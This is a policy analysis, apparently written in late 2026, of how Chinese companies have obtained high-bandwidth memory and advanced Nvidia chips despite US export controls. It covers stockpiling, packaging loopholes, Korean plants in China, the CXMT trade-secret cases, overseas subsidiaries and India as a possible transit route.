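460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an export license for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a limit that all HBM in production at the time exceeded. It limited density rather than speed alone so that chip designers could not get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The bureau's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies from the United States and certain partner countries, including South Korea, to make some sales of memory with a density below 3.3. HBM2E exceeds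 that threshold and does not qualify.

Licensing also depends on who owns the buyer. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS presumes that it will approve licenses for companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside D:5 countries and Macau, and refuse the rest. A European company's plant in Shanghai therefore has a good chance of getting HBM, while a Chinese chip designer has almost none. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to HBM made in South Korea, so the United States did not need the South Korean government to adopt its own.

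The HBM control does not apply once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. BIS then assesses the performance of the whole chip. Korean HBM can therefore still enter China lawfully inside Nvidia chips that the United States has approved. Tang and Tran cited estimates of just under one million H200s. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, so selling that many to China would bring in almost six million stacks. These chips would add to China's computing power without giving Huawei memory for its own chips.

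### What Chinese buyers stockpiled

BIS announced the HBM control on December 2, 2024, but gave exporters until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to an estimate by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put Samsung's total direct shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

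Samsung had a commercial reason to sell, because it had failed to win much HBM business from Western AI chip companies. News reports had been predicting the restrictions for months, so Chinese customers knew they might not get another chance to buy.

These sales were generally lawful if the buyers were not on the Entity List. Huawei was on the list, and the United States had restricted sales of foreign-made chips to it since 2020. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. If so, the legality of Samsung's sales would depend mainly on what it knew about those customers. According to TrendForce's summary of a CSIS report, Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year's production, and may have bought much of it from Samsung through shell companies before the control.

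China has struggled to replace this supply. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese production could supply about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100. Both figures are below the 805,000 Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025, when it still had foreign memory in stock.

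Later evidence gives some support to the lower estimate. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated in June that about 35 percent of the memory chips CXMT made for eight-layer HBM3 worked, and that about 70 percent of its attempts to stack and package them succeeded. The overall yield was therefore only about

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25 percent.

CXMT also had little reason to make more HBM than the government wanted, because ordinary DRAM was more profitable during the global memory shortage.

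### HBM in loosely assembled packages

The exemption for packaged chips created another way to obtain HBM. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Samsung memory was reaching China through a distributor and a chip design company. A contractor put the HBM in a package with a cheap processor, and the design company shipped the package to China, where a buyer could take the memory out and use it in an AI chip.

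Patel and colleagues described the shipments as technically allowed because the finished package was too slow to need a license. This is doubtful, because BIS exempts packages whose main function is processing, and a package with a processor included only to disguise a shipment of memory does not obviously qualify. SemiAnalysis later described the chips as non-functional and called the scheme smuggling.

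The public evidence for the scheme is mostly circumstantial. The distributor's revenue rose sharply after the HBM control took effect, which fits the account but could have other causes. By September 2025 revenue had returned to normal, and Patel and colleagues believed the shipments had stopped after they exposed the scheme. The account does not show that Samsung knew what would happen to the memory it sold to the distributor.

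Some HBM probably still reached Chinese companies in 2026. Wang and colleagues heard from people in the industry that it was moving through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries, but they did not estimate how much. The memory shortage should make Samsung and SK Hynix less willing to risk such sales, since they can easily sell the same HBM elsewhere.

### What the Korean factories in China make

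Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. It also packages chips in Chongqing. Industry estimates in recent years have generally put Xi'an at 30 to 40 percent of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. The Chinese plants do not make the companies' most advanced chips.

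The American controls of October 2022 could have gradually made these plants uncompetitive. Memory prices usually fall over time, so a plant has to keep replacing its machines with ones that produce more bits per wafer. An expert quoted by 권 says the plants need constant upgrades to reduce their costs. Nearly all of these upgrades would involve some American equipment.

The United States did not want to cause this much harm to companies from an allied country, or to the world's memory supply. It therefore gave the plants special permission, in several forms:

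| Period | US permission | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year authorization | Suspended the new license requirements for the plants |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end-user status | Let suppliers ship approved types of equipment indefinitely, without individual licenses |
| 2026 | Annual licenses | Allowed a year's equipment shipments |
| 2027 | Not yet granted by December 9, 2026 | |

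The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives validated end-user status to particular facilities after checking them. Samsung and SK Hynix had this status before 2022, but for a narrower range of goods. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) updated the list of goods that the Xi'an and Wuxi plants could receive.

### How the permission became temporary

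On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would end the arrangement. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian plants from the list of validated end users, effective December 31. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities Owned by Samsung* (2025), BIS called the program a "loophole". It argued that foreign companies had a privilege that no American-owned chip plant in China had. BIS said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep operating, but did not intend to license higher capacity or better technology.

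In December 2025 the United States granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to ship chipmaking tools to their plants in China in 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, which cites two people familiar with the matter. TSMC got an annual license for its Nanjing plant at about the same time. TSMC said its suppliers would not need individual licenses, in a statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025). If the Korean licenses work the same way, the main practical change is that BIS can now review the plants' needs every year and use its approval as leverage.

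Samsung and SK Hynix responded by investing while they still could. In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (August 2026) reported that both were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. It is unclear how this fits with the policy against technology upgrades that BIS announced a year earlier. In memory production, replacing an old machine often improves the technology too, so it is hard to distinguish maintaining a plant from upgrading it.

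A dispute over Dalian shows how this uncertainty hurts both countries. SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State, and wanted to expand production in Dalian to help pay for them. The US government delayed approval of equipment for Dalian, and in early December 2026 Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. Solidigm told the press only that it was considering options and had made no firm plans.

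### Have the plants passed technology to Chinese companies?

The public record does not show that a Chinese chipmaker has obtained equipment or memory technology from the Samsung or SK Hynix plants. Used machines from the two companies did reach China in the past, but through equipment dealers.

The closest case involves an SK Hynix employee who had worked at the company's office in China. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese* (2026) reports that the employee printed or photographed documents from an internal server. The documents concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, rather than memory. The employee gave the secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026). The Seoul High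 Court upheld an 18-month sentence in August 2026.

In 2023 Korean prosecutors also charged a former Samsung executive with stealing factory designs to build a copy of a Samsung plant in Xi'an, about 1.5 kilometers from Samsung's existing plant there. The copy was never built, and the case is not evidence that production technology leaked from the Xi'an plant.

Less visible transfers are still likely. The plants have trained many Chinese engineers, who may take their general skills to a local competitor without committing a crime. Local suppliers also learn from serving a demanding customer. Neither leaves the kind of evidence that would come out in court, and it's hard to say how much they have helped Chinese companies.

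### The CXMT prosecutions

The evidence is much stronger that former employees in South Korea took memory technology to China. CXMT began in 2016 as a project backed by the city government of Hefei. It later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker, and hired some former Qimonda engineers. The patents gave CXMT a design for a memory cell, but it still had to learn how to manufacture chips in volume.

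Korean prosecutors say that CXMT obtained much of this knowledge from Samsung. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) developing the 18-nanometer DRAM process at issue in the case, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*. The leak began in 2016. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, and alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

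The courts have largely supported the prosecutors' account. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that a South Korean court described a plan called "Project Hefei" and the copying of a 620-step recipe. Such a recipe would have saved CXMT much trial and error, since it records which combination of steps produces working chips.

Former Samsung employees have described the leak in court. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at Samsung, testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, September 2026) reports that a former Samsung manager, while appealing a long sentence, admitted guilt for the first time and told the court that the process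 CXMT used was Samsung's. The manager may have hoped the admission would shorten the sentence, but it is consistent with the court's description of the recipe.

The value of what CXMT gained is less certain. 유 reports estimated losses to the South Korean economy of tens of trillions of won, while the prison sentence in the case was six years and four months. The loss estimate depends on how well CXMT would have done without the leak. Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's progress partly to Qimonda's technology, Chinese engineers returning from abroad, and a city government willing to fund losses for nearly a decade. Patel and colleagues say American and Japanese equipment makers also taught CXMT parts of the process. The 1.6 trillion won Samsung spent developing the process is a firmer figure, but it doesn't measure the harm from the leak.

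The leak may also help explain why CXMT is better at DRAM than at HBM. The cases mostly concern making individual memory chips. HBM also requires stacking the chips without cracking or overheating them, which CXMT is still learning to do.

### South Korea's law on core technologies

Prosecutors brought these cases under laws on trade secrets and industrial technology. The Industrial Technology Protection Act lets the South Korean government designate "national core technologies", whose loss could seriously harm national security or the economy. Advanced DRAM processes are on the list. A company generally needs government approval to export a core technology that it developed with state funding, and has to report exports of other core technologies.

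Anyone who illegally transfers a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. A revision that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won. It also made cases easier to prove, since prosecutors now only have to show that defendants knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was their purpose. In the survey that 유 reports, 90 percent of respondents wanted tougher punishment.

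Korean law still allows a good deal of technology to reach China. Samsung can apply to send a core technology to its own plant in Xi'an, and a Korean engineer can often work lawfully for CXMT without taking secrets there. The American rules of 2022 were stricter about such work, since they applied even to US citizens who used only their own skills.

### Trade with China and the alliance with the United States

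About 18 percent of South Korea's exports went to China in 2025 and 17 percent to the United States, according to South Korean trade ministry figures. China's share was almost 27 percent in 2018. But the chip industry relies on China more than the rest of the economy does. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought roughly half of South Korea's chip exports in 2024, although Chinese factories put many of these chips into phones and computers for customers elsewhere.

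South Korean officials and companies argue that the United States should take this dependence into account. Samsung and SK Hynix built their Chinese plants when US policy allowed it, and they cannot move them. If the plants declined, CXMT and its Chinese rival YMTC could take their customers, and the world would have less memory during a shortage. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues more broadly that American plans for the chip industry depend on Korean cooperation. SK Hynix and Samsung together hold 83 percent of the HBM market, which is strong evidence for this because American AI companies could not replace them.

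American officials reply that the two companies depend on American equipment and that South Korea relies on the United States for defense. They also object to the concentration of memory production in South Korea. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that the US trade representative has proposed additional duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products, and that the Trump administration has threatened Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs if they do not expand production in the United States. The trade representative says Korean companies have over 70 percent of the DRAM market. This was about right in mid-2025, but Counterpoint Research puts Samsung and SK Hynix at 63 percent a year later, partly because CXMT had grown.

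South Korea's dependence on China is a better argument for protecting its companies' factories there than for selling HBM to China. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose billions of dollars of investment if their Chinese plants closed, but they have plenty of other customers for HBM because it is in short supply. South Korea also has a security interest in keeping its lead over Chinese memory makers, which is one reason it vigorously prosecutes leaks to CXMT while resisting limits on its own companies' business in China.

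Samsung and SK Hynix are starting to depend on Chinese technology as well as Chinese customers. They have reportedly agreed to license patents from YMTC for bonding wafers together to make denser NAND. A draft Chinese export rule would require Beijing's approval for transfers of this technology, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). China could then use its own export controls to pressure the two companies.

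## Buying chips through subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company can use advanced AI chips without bringing them into China. It can set up or buy a company in Malaysia, for example, which orders servers with these chips and installs them in a local data center. Engineers in China then use the servers over the internet, much as they use servers at home that may also be hundreds of miles away.

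The buyer is a Malaysian company with a Malaysian address, and the servers stay in Malaysia, so a control based only on destination does not restrict the purchase. The order may contain no false statements for the seller to detect.

Many of these subsidiaries have an ordinary business purpose. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba have many customers outside China, and data centers near those customers respond faster. But the parent company can train a language model at night on the same servers that recommend videos to Indonesians during the day.

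### The headquarters test

The headquarters test of October 2023 was meant to cover these purchases by basing the license requirement on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a Malaysian company ordering servers may be owned by a Singapore company, which is owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is owned by a company in Shenzhen. The seller then has to trace the ownership to Shenzhen and apply for a license, which BIS will probably refuse.

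The test applies even if the Chinese parent is not on the Entity List and has no link to the military. It covers a Malaysian subsidiary of the games and messaging company Tencent, for example, or a Chinese company's subsidiary in India. But it restricts only advanced chips and products that contain them, so these subsidiaries can still buy ordinary American computers.

### How the test came into doubt

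The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 accidentally made the test's status unclear. The test had been in a part of the EAR that restricts particular users and uses. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a section that required a license for sales to every country. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

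Exporters could read this announcement in two ways. If BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, like any other Malaysian company. If BIS had stopped enforcing only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, the subsidiary still needed a license, because the headquarters test predated that rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had not moved the test for a less powerful group of chips, so the rules were clearer for those chips than for the most powerful ones.

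BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, more than a year after its announcement. It said that the headquarters test had applied all along and that its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement did not extend to sales to Chinese-owned companies. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added on June 17 that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips, which mattered because data centers usually buy complete servers.

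The guidance did not require Chinese subsidiaries to give up the chips they already had. BIS said that "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their equipment "until further notice". It did not say how it would decide which operators were bona fide.

The legality of the purchases made that year is still disputed. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that administration officials worried that Chinese companies had bought the chips legally. BIS's position implies that sellers without a license broke the rules. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that confused companies may have broken them unintentionally.

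The confusion would make these sales hard to punish. A criminal case requires proof that the seller broke the law willfully, and a seller could point to BIS's own announcement. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but it would have to explain why it let the misunderstanding last for a year.

### How many chips the subsidiaries bought

The only public estimate of these purchases is very weak. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports that a single unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The article is unclear about whether this means chips or servers, which often hold eight chips each. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips companies exported during the year.

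Prices give a rough check. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian company had paid about $100 million for server racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

$100 million ÷ 2,300 ≈ $43,000 per chip.

At that price, 200,000 chips would cost almost $9 billion. Several Chinese technology companies together could afford this, so the estimate is possible if it refers to chips. The same number of eight-chip servers would cost around $70 billion, which is hard to believe.

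Tom's Hardware suggests that purchases by subsidiaries could help explain a 366 percent increase in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. But American cloud companies were also building large data centers in Malaysia, and import figures do not show who owns the buyer.

Nvidia denies that it sold chips through this gap. According to Blaze News' *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*, which cites Al Jazeera, Nvidia said it had already been following the rules as BIS clarified them, and that its "sales and vetting process is correct". But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which then sell the finished machines, and some of those companies may have read BIS's announcement differently.

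Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap "a HUGE problem" in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Kim, blamed the administration in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* for not updating the rules in a year and a half, and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. They said the failure "may have inadvertently allowed" the chips to reach companies headquartered in China, but didn't say how many chips had.

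### Chips made to order

A Chinese company can also have its overseas subsidiary design a chip and order it from a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. Similarly, before 2025, Huawei used an intermediary to obtain chips from TSMC while on the Entity List. Senator Elizabeth Warren put the number of chips at potentially millions in a letter dated July 17, 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

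In January 2025, BIS responded to the Huawei case with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It requires manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor they make for an outside designer is above the performance limits, unless certain checks show otherwise. But the presumption only determines how the chip is classified. The requirement for a license to send that chip to Singapore came from a separate worldwide rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025.

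Warren argued that BIS had therefore disabled its own safeguard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would violate the controls, but that prohibition helps only if the manufacturer can recognize the front. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule was designed for cases where it can't. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kim raised the same issue in June, writing that the gap "would substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing power, according to the Miami Herald.

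BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) narrowed the gap by requiring a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, unless the buyer is American-owned. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved or authorized the designer.

### Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List

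The Entity List covers more items than the headquarters test, because it usually requires a license for a listed company to receive nearly anything subject to the EAR, not only advanced chips. But it does not cover the company's subsidiaries unless BIS names them too, because they are separate legal persons.

SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition software, is an early example. BIS added SenseTime's main Beijing company to the Entity List in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. When SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong two years later, it told investors that the restrictions did not apply to other companies in the group. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that SenseTime was using subsidiaries to buy restricted American technology. SenseTime said it complied with the relevant laws.

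Whether SenseTime's purchases were legal depends on what it bought and when. Until October 2022, a subsidiary that BIS had not listed could generally buy Nvidia's best chips, even in China, as long as it was not buying them for the listed company. From then until the headquarters test took effect in November 2023, only a subsidiary outside China could do so.

Kharon, a firm that sells data on corporate ownership and sanctions, quotes BIS's view that an unlisted subsidiary would likely violate the controls if it bought for its listed parent as "an agent, a front, or a shell company". But to prove a violation, BIS would usually have to show that the goods, or the benefit of them, went to the parent, and the subsidiary can say it bought the servers for its own business.

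### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur, one of China's largest makers of servers, is a more recent example. BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023, but not its sales company in California, which changed its name from Inspur Systems to Aivres Systems. According to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, the company kept the same offices and staff.

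Inspur's links with Aivres then became harder to see. Asia Times reports that Inspur's listed company still described Aivres as a wholly owned subsidiary in August 2023, but did not mention it in the annual report published the following April. In March 2025 BIS added six more Inspur companies to the list for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military, but again left out Aivres. Five of the six were in China and one was in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

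Aivres became a large exporter of AI servers. Asia Times reports that the New York Times used shipping records to estimate that Aivres sent at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, which would be about 70,000 chips at $43,000 each. The newspaper found that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

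In the Indonesian purchase that the Wall Street Journal described, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which supplied the servers to a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Indonesian company then gave INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, access to them. Tom's Hardware says that the Indonesian company operated the machines in Jakarta and that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Some other accounts say the chips went to China.

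Because Aivres was in the United States, Nvidia needed no export license to deliver chips to it in California. The headquarters test, as BIS restated it in May 2026, covers destinations outside the United States. When Aivres shipped the finished servers abroad, it was the exporter, and the test applied to the company receiving them. If that company was Indonesian-owned, Aivres generally needed no license until November 2026.

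Adding Aivres to the Entity List might not be straightforward either, because the export control law of 2018 authorizes a list of "foreign persons" and Aivres is a Californian company. BIS could use other powers, such as an order denying a company the right to export, but it would need a legal basis for such an order.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with the export rules. His statement does not address the main criticism, that the sales may have been legal. Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest level in its partner program, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a later investigation by the American broadcaster CBS.

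CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on November 25 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Faisal identifies the second, after Aivres, as RiCloud AI, a San Jose data center company whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and Nvidia reports sales to it as domestic.

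CBS also found that RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. An unusual customer is a reason for Nvidia to ask questions but not evidence of a violation, and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

### The 50 percent rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with the subsidiaries of listed companies. Its Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to any foreign company if listed parties together owned at least half of it, directly or indirectly. The listed parties include companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military users, and some people and companies under Treasury Department sanctions. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS modeled the rule on one the Treasury had long used for sanctions.

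Kharon illustrates the rule with a chain of companies. Two companies on the Entity List, A and B, own shares in company C, which owns half of company D. BIS has not listed C or D.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 35% of C, and B owns 15% | 35% + 15% = 50% | The rule covers C |
| C owns 50% of D | C now counts as a restricted owner, with 50% | The rule covers D |

A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of D (50% × 50%), but the rule still covers D because the calculation starts again at each level. This makes it harder for a listed company to escape the rule by adding subsidiaries. But if B sold 1 percent of C to an unlisted buyer, the listed share of C would fall to 49 percent. The rule would then cover neither C nor D, unless other listed parties owned shares in them.

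Under the rule, an exporter that knew a foreign customer had a listed owner also had to determine the size of that owner's stake. If it could not, it needed a license to make the sale. This would give customers a reason to disclose their ownership, since those that didn't could lose access to American goods.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it on November 10, 2025. Although the suspension was part of a trade agreement with China, it applied to companies in every country, according to Thompson Hine. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) told companies to use the year to learn more about their customers' ownership, because the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted.

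BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that an extension was coming, citing negotiations on a broader agreement with China, according to Kharon. As of December 2026, therefore, listing a parent company still does not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. The headquarters test remains in force, but it covers only advanced chips.

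### Where ownership tests fail

The 50 percent rule would not have stopped the sales to Aivres even if it had been in force. According to the Wall Street Journal, Inspur's stake was 33 percent, which PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes as a stake in Aivres's parent company. The rule also does not apply to companies based in the United States. Some Chinese commentators claim that a state-owned company, China Greatwall Technology, now fully controls Aivres, but Asia Times notes that they cite no official announcement. China Greatwall is not on the Entity List.

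These tests give different results for different buyers. The table shows how they would have applied to advanced chip orders in early November 2026, just before the new rule, if the 50 percent rule had not been suspended.

| Buyer | Headquarters test | 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company that an unlisted Chinese company owns completely | License required | No license required |
| Malaysian company that a listed Chinese company owns completely | License required | License required |
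| Malaysian company with a local majority owner and a listed Chinese company holding 33% | Probably no license required | No license required, but the exporter should investigate |
| Chinese-owned company taking delivery in California | No license required | No license required |
| Malaysian-owned company whose main customer is Chinese | No license required | No license required |

A Chinese company with a third of a business's shares can have a great deal of control over it if it also lends the business money, chooses its managers, or is its only supplier. The 50 percent rule counts only ownership, although BIS treats a large minority stake as a red flag. The headquarters test has no fixed percentage, and the May 2026 guidance does not explain when a shareholder becomes an "ultimate parent". BIS could argue that a controlling minority owner qualifies, but an exporter would find this hard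 to judge from outside.

Nominee owners are a harder problem because they hold shares in their own name on someone else's behalf, so the company register may show only a local businessperson. If the real owner is a listed company, hiding this from an exporter is likely to be illegal, but BIS has to discover it first. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates sanctions evasion, lists opaque ownership among the ways China gets Nvidia chips and gives the Singapore company Megaspeed as an example.

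BIS also needs evidence, and often months, to list a company, while the owners can replace it in days. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* describes a New York Times investigation that found new companies taking over the trade when the United States restricted old ones. The transactions ranged from a few hundred chips to an order worth $103 million.

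The headquarters test can also miss Chinese ownership that is public. It refers to a parent company, but a Chinese citizen can personally own a Singapore company that has no corporate parent. If that company really has its headquarters in Singapore, the test may not apply. BIS goes further in its November 2026 rule, which expects chip exporters and data centers to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in D:5 countries or Macau when they check who will use the computing power.

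No ownership test covers a company that is independent of its Chinese customer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CNBC* (2026) reports that ByteDance was adding Blackwell capacity in Malaysia through an Nvidia partner. In such an arrangement, ByteDance can promise to rent most of the computing power for several years, and the company that buys the chips can borrow against that promise to pay for the servers. The Chinese customer then largely determines whether the data center gets built, without owning any part of the company.

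## India as a place to import chips

A company that cannot get a license for advanced AI chips could try to import them through a subsidiary in India. It could then run the chips in an Indian data center, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia, or ship them on to China. There is no documented case of a Chinese company doing either through an Indian subsidiary. The strongest evidence of restricted chips passing through India concerns an Indian drug company that sent about 8,000 restricted chips to Russia in 2024.

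### Where the idea comes from

Discussion of the subsidiary route has mostly been about Southeast Asia. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a lawyer who advises companies in the region and thinks Chinese companies can get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up subsidiaries there. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 forecast by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, named India among the ten countries from which smugglers were most likely to re-export chips to China. Neither publication suggests that a Chinese company open an Indian subsidiary.

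IAPS looked for countries where a large chip order would not seem unusual. It used electronics imports, AI investment, data centers and the number of authorized distributors as signs of ordinary demand. India had five distributors for Nvidia and AMD, while Malaysia and Singapore had three each. IAPS was less confident about shipping chips from India to China. It rated this step as "maybe" feasible and described its ratings as rough guesses.

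The headquarters test requires a license for a Chinese company's Indian subsidiary to buy the chips, but a French company's Indian subsidiary generally needs no license to buy them and use them in India. Either subsidiary would need a license to send them to China.

### Evidence of chips moving from India toward China

Trade records show traders using India for re-exports. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. The C4ADS summary has no separate figure for India. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so the real number is probably higher.

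*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), a public-records investigation by the group All Eyes on Wagner, found that a Mumbai company supplied A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to companies in Malaysia in 2024. In early 2025, a Malaysian freight company sent an A100 board and a package labeled as an H100 to a buyer in Chengdu. The investigators could not identify the freight company's supplier, so no evidence connects the Mumbai company's chips to Chengdu. Sending A100s from India to Malaysia generally required no US license at the time.

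The same investigation found that a Vietnamese company shipped A100s to a Chinese electronics manufacturer's subsidiary in Hong Kong. The Vietnamese company also appears to belong to the manufacturer, which makes this case closer to the subsidiary route.

### India's limits on Chinese investment

A Chinese company would have trouble opening an Indian data center. In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for investments from countries that share a land border with it. The requirement also applies if an investment's beneficial owner is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by investing through Singapore. Relations worsened that June, when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on the border and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps.

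The ban also left TikTok with no users in India, which removed an ordinary business reason for ByteDance to put servers there. Alibaba's cloud business had data centers in Mumbai but closed them in 2024 while expanding in Southeast Asia.

The approval rule covers investment but not customers, so an Indian-owned data center can buy chips and rent them to a Chinese company without needing approval under this rule. The American rules on remote access may still apply.

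### Does India control exports of AI servers?

India's list of strategic goods is called SCOMET, short for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade, part of the commerce ministry, licenses most exports of goods on the list. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and one category of SCOMET largely follows that group's control list.

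SCOMET has no equivalent of the American TPP limit, but it does cover fast computers. The Wassenaar measure, called adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the speed of an ordinary processor by 0.3. An H100 can do about 34 trillion of these calculations per second. For a server with eight of them, this gives

8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82.

Wassenaar's limit in recent years has been 70, so a server with eight H100s appears to need an Indian export license. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips scores only about 3, because Nvidia sharply reduced their 64-bit speed in favor of speed on the shorter numbers that AI uses. India's list may therefore cover an older AI server and miss a much better one.

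Since November 2023, India has also generally required companies to get an online authorization from the same directorate to import servers. This gives the government a record of who is buying servers, but the machines that went to Russia in 2024 arrived while the system was in force.

### India under successive American rules

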